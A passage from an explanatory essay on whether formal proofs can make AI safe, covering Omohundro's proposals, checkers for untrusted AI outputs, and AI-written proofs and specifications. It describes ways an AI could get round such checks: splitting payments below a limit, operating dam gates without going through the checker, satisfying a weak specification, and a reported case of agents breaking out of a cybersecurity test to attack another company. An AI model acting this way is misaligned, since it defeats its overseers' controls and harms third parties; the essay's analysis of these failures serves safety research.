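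This problem also affects one of the advocates' favourite examples, a machine that makes DNA but provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine can compare each order with the list, and proving that it always does so seems quite feasible. But an attacker might order a slightly different sequence that is just as dangerous. Nobody knows enough biology to write a specification that forbids anything harmful to people. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic said a proposal of this kind would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favoured using AI to write verified software, but did not see it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

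A reader asked Omohundro whether he thought anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He answered that he was focusing on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. The reader objected that a hostile AGI could build what it needed outside the protected systems. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and said that his long-term designs would require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure. This requirement is political as well as technical, because every country and company would have to accept it.

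### The whole AI, a component or an output

Omohundro proposed changing what the proof would cover. The hope for friendly AI was to prove something about the whole AI, such as that it will never try to harm anyone. A second kind of proof might cover only a component, such as a bank's payment program or the lock on a computer. A third kind concerns something an untrusted AI produces, such as a plan for a dam's gates, which a separate program checks before anyone uses it.

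The definition of AI matters most for the first kind. If AI means a few hundred fixed rules, it is an ordinary program, and someone can at least try to prove that the rules never recommend two particular drugs together. Under Wang's definition, an AI system keeps forming new goals, so there may be no fixed behaviour to prove anything about. But the definition alone doesn't determine what can be proved. Fixed medical rules may still lack a formal property Q that defines good advice, and an engineer may be able to prove that an adaptive system's learning never changes certain parts of it.

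A component can be proved correct only if its job can be stated as a formal property, Q, which is possible for a brake controller but not for a pedestrian detector. This is true whether or not people call the surrounding system AI.

A check on an output depends even less on the definition, because the result doesn't depend on what produced the output. The checker will accept a safe plan for the dam from an expert system, a neural network, an engineer or a random-number generator. But it must test the plan together with everything else the AI has done. If the bank's program checked only that each payment was below £1,000, the AI could empty the account with a hundred payments of £999. The checker also can't protect the dam if the AI can operate the gates without going through it. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their cybersecurity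 skills and attacked another company's systems. Checking only the answers they submitted would not have prevented the attack.

The dam also needs a safe default for when the AI fails to produce a proof, because rain can keep raising the water level after a plan is rejected. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar backup system for cars, which has a simpler specification and takes over when the assumptions of the main proof no longer hold.

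### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to match a person with a PhD at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that Lean had checked, so readers don't have to trust the AI to accept the result.

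This also makes proofs about software much less work. The proof of seL4, the operating-system core from the 2000s, took specialists many years. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked AI models to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Those results are more than a year old, and models have since become much better at proof.

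In those tests, the models were given the specification. William Uther had told Kruel that the main difficulty in automatic programming had been specifying what people wanted, and that computers were quite effective once someone had done so. Another 2025 benchmark, VERINA, tested writing specifications and writing proofs separately on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. On the first attempt, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for about half of the tasks and a successful proof for fewer than 5%. For small tasks with known answers, proofs were therefore harder to write than specifications.

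People have no correct specification for most of what they want from a general AI, so they can't check the model's version against one. Unusually, researchers had agreed on the statement of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for more than 20 years, so readers only had to check that OpenAI had proved the right theorem. If an AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can make the proof easy by requiring too little, as with the specification for sorting that an empty list would satisfy.

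Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make good specifications easier to write, partly by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. That would work well for sorting. If the AI points out that one specification accepts the empty list and another rejects it, anyone who wants a sorted list can immediately see which is right. An AI could also have asked the shop owner whether a customer who appears twice on the list should get one letter or two.

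People can answer questions like these if they know what they want but forgot to say it. For a medical adviser, the AI could find patients for whom two proposed rules recommend different drugs and show their cases to eight specialists. If the specialists split four to four, as they did over one of MYCIN's prescriptions, the hospital would know exactly what they disagreed about, but somebody would still have to decide which treatment the specification should allow.
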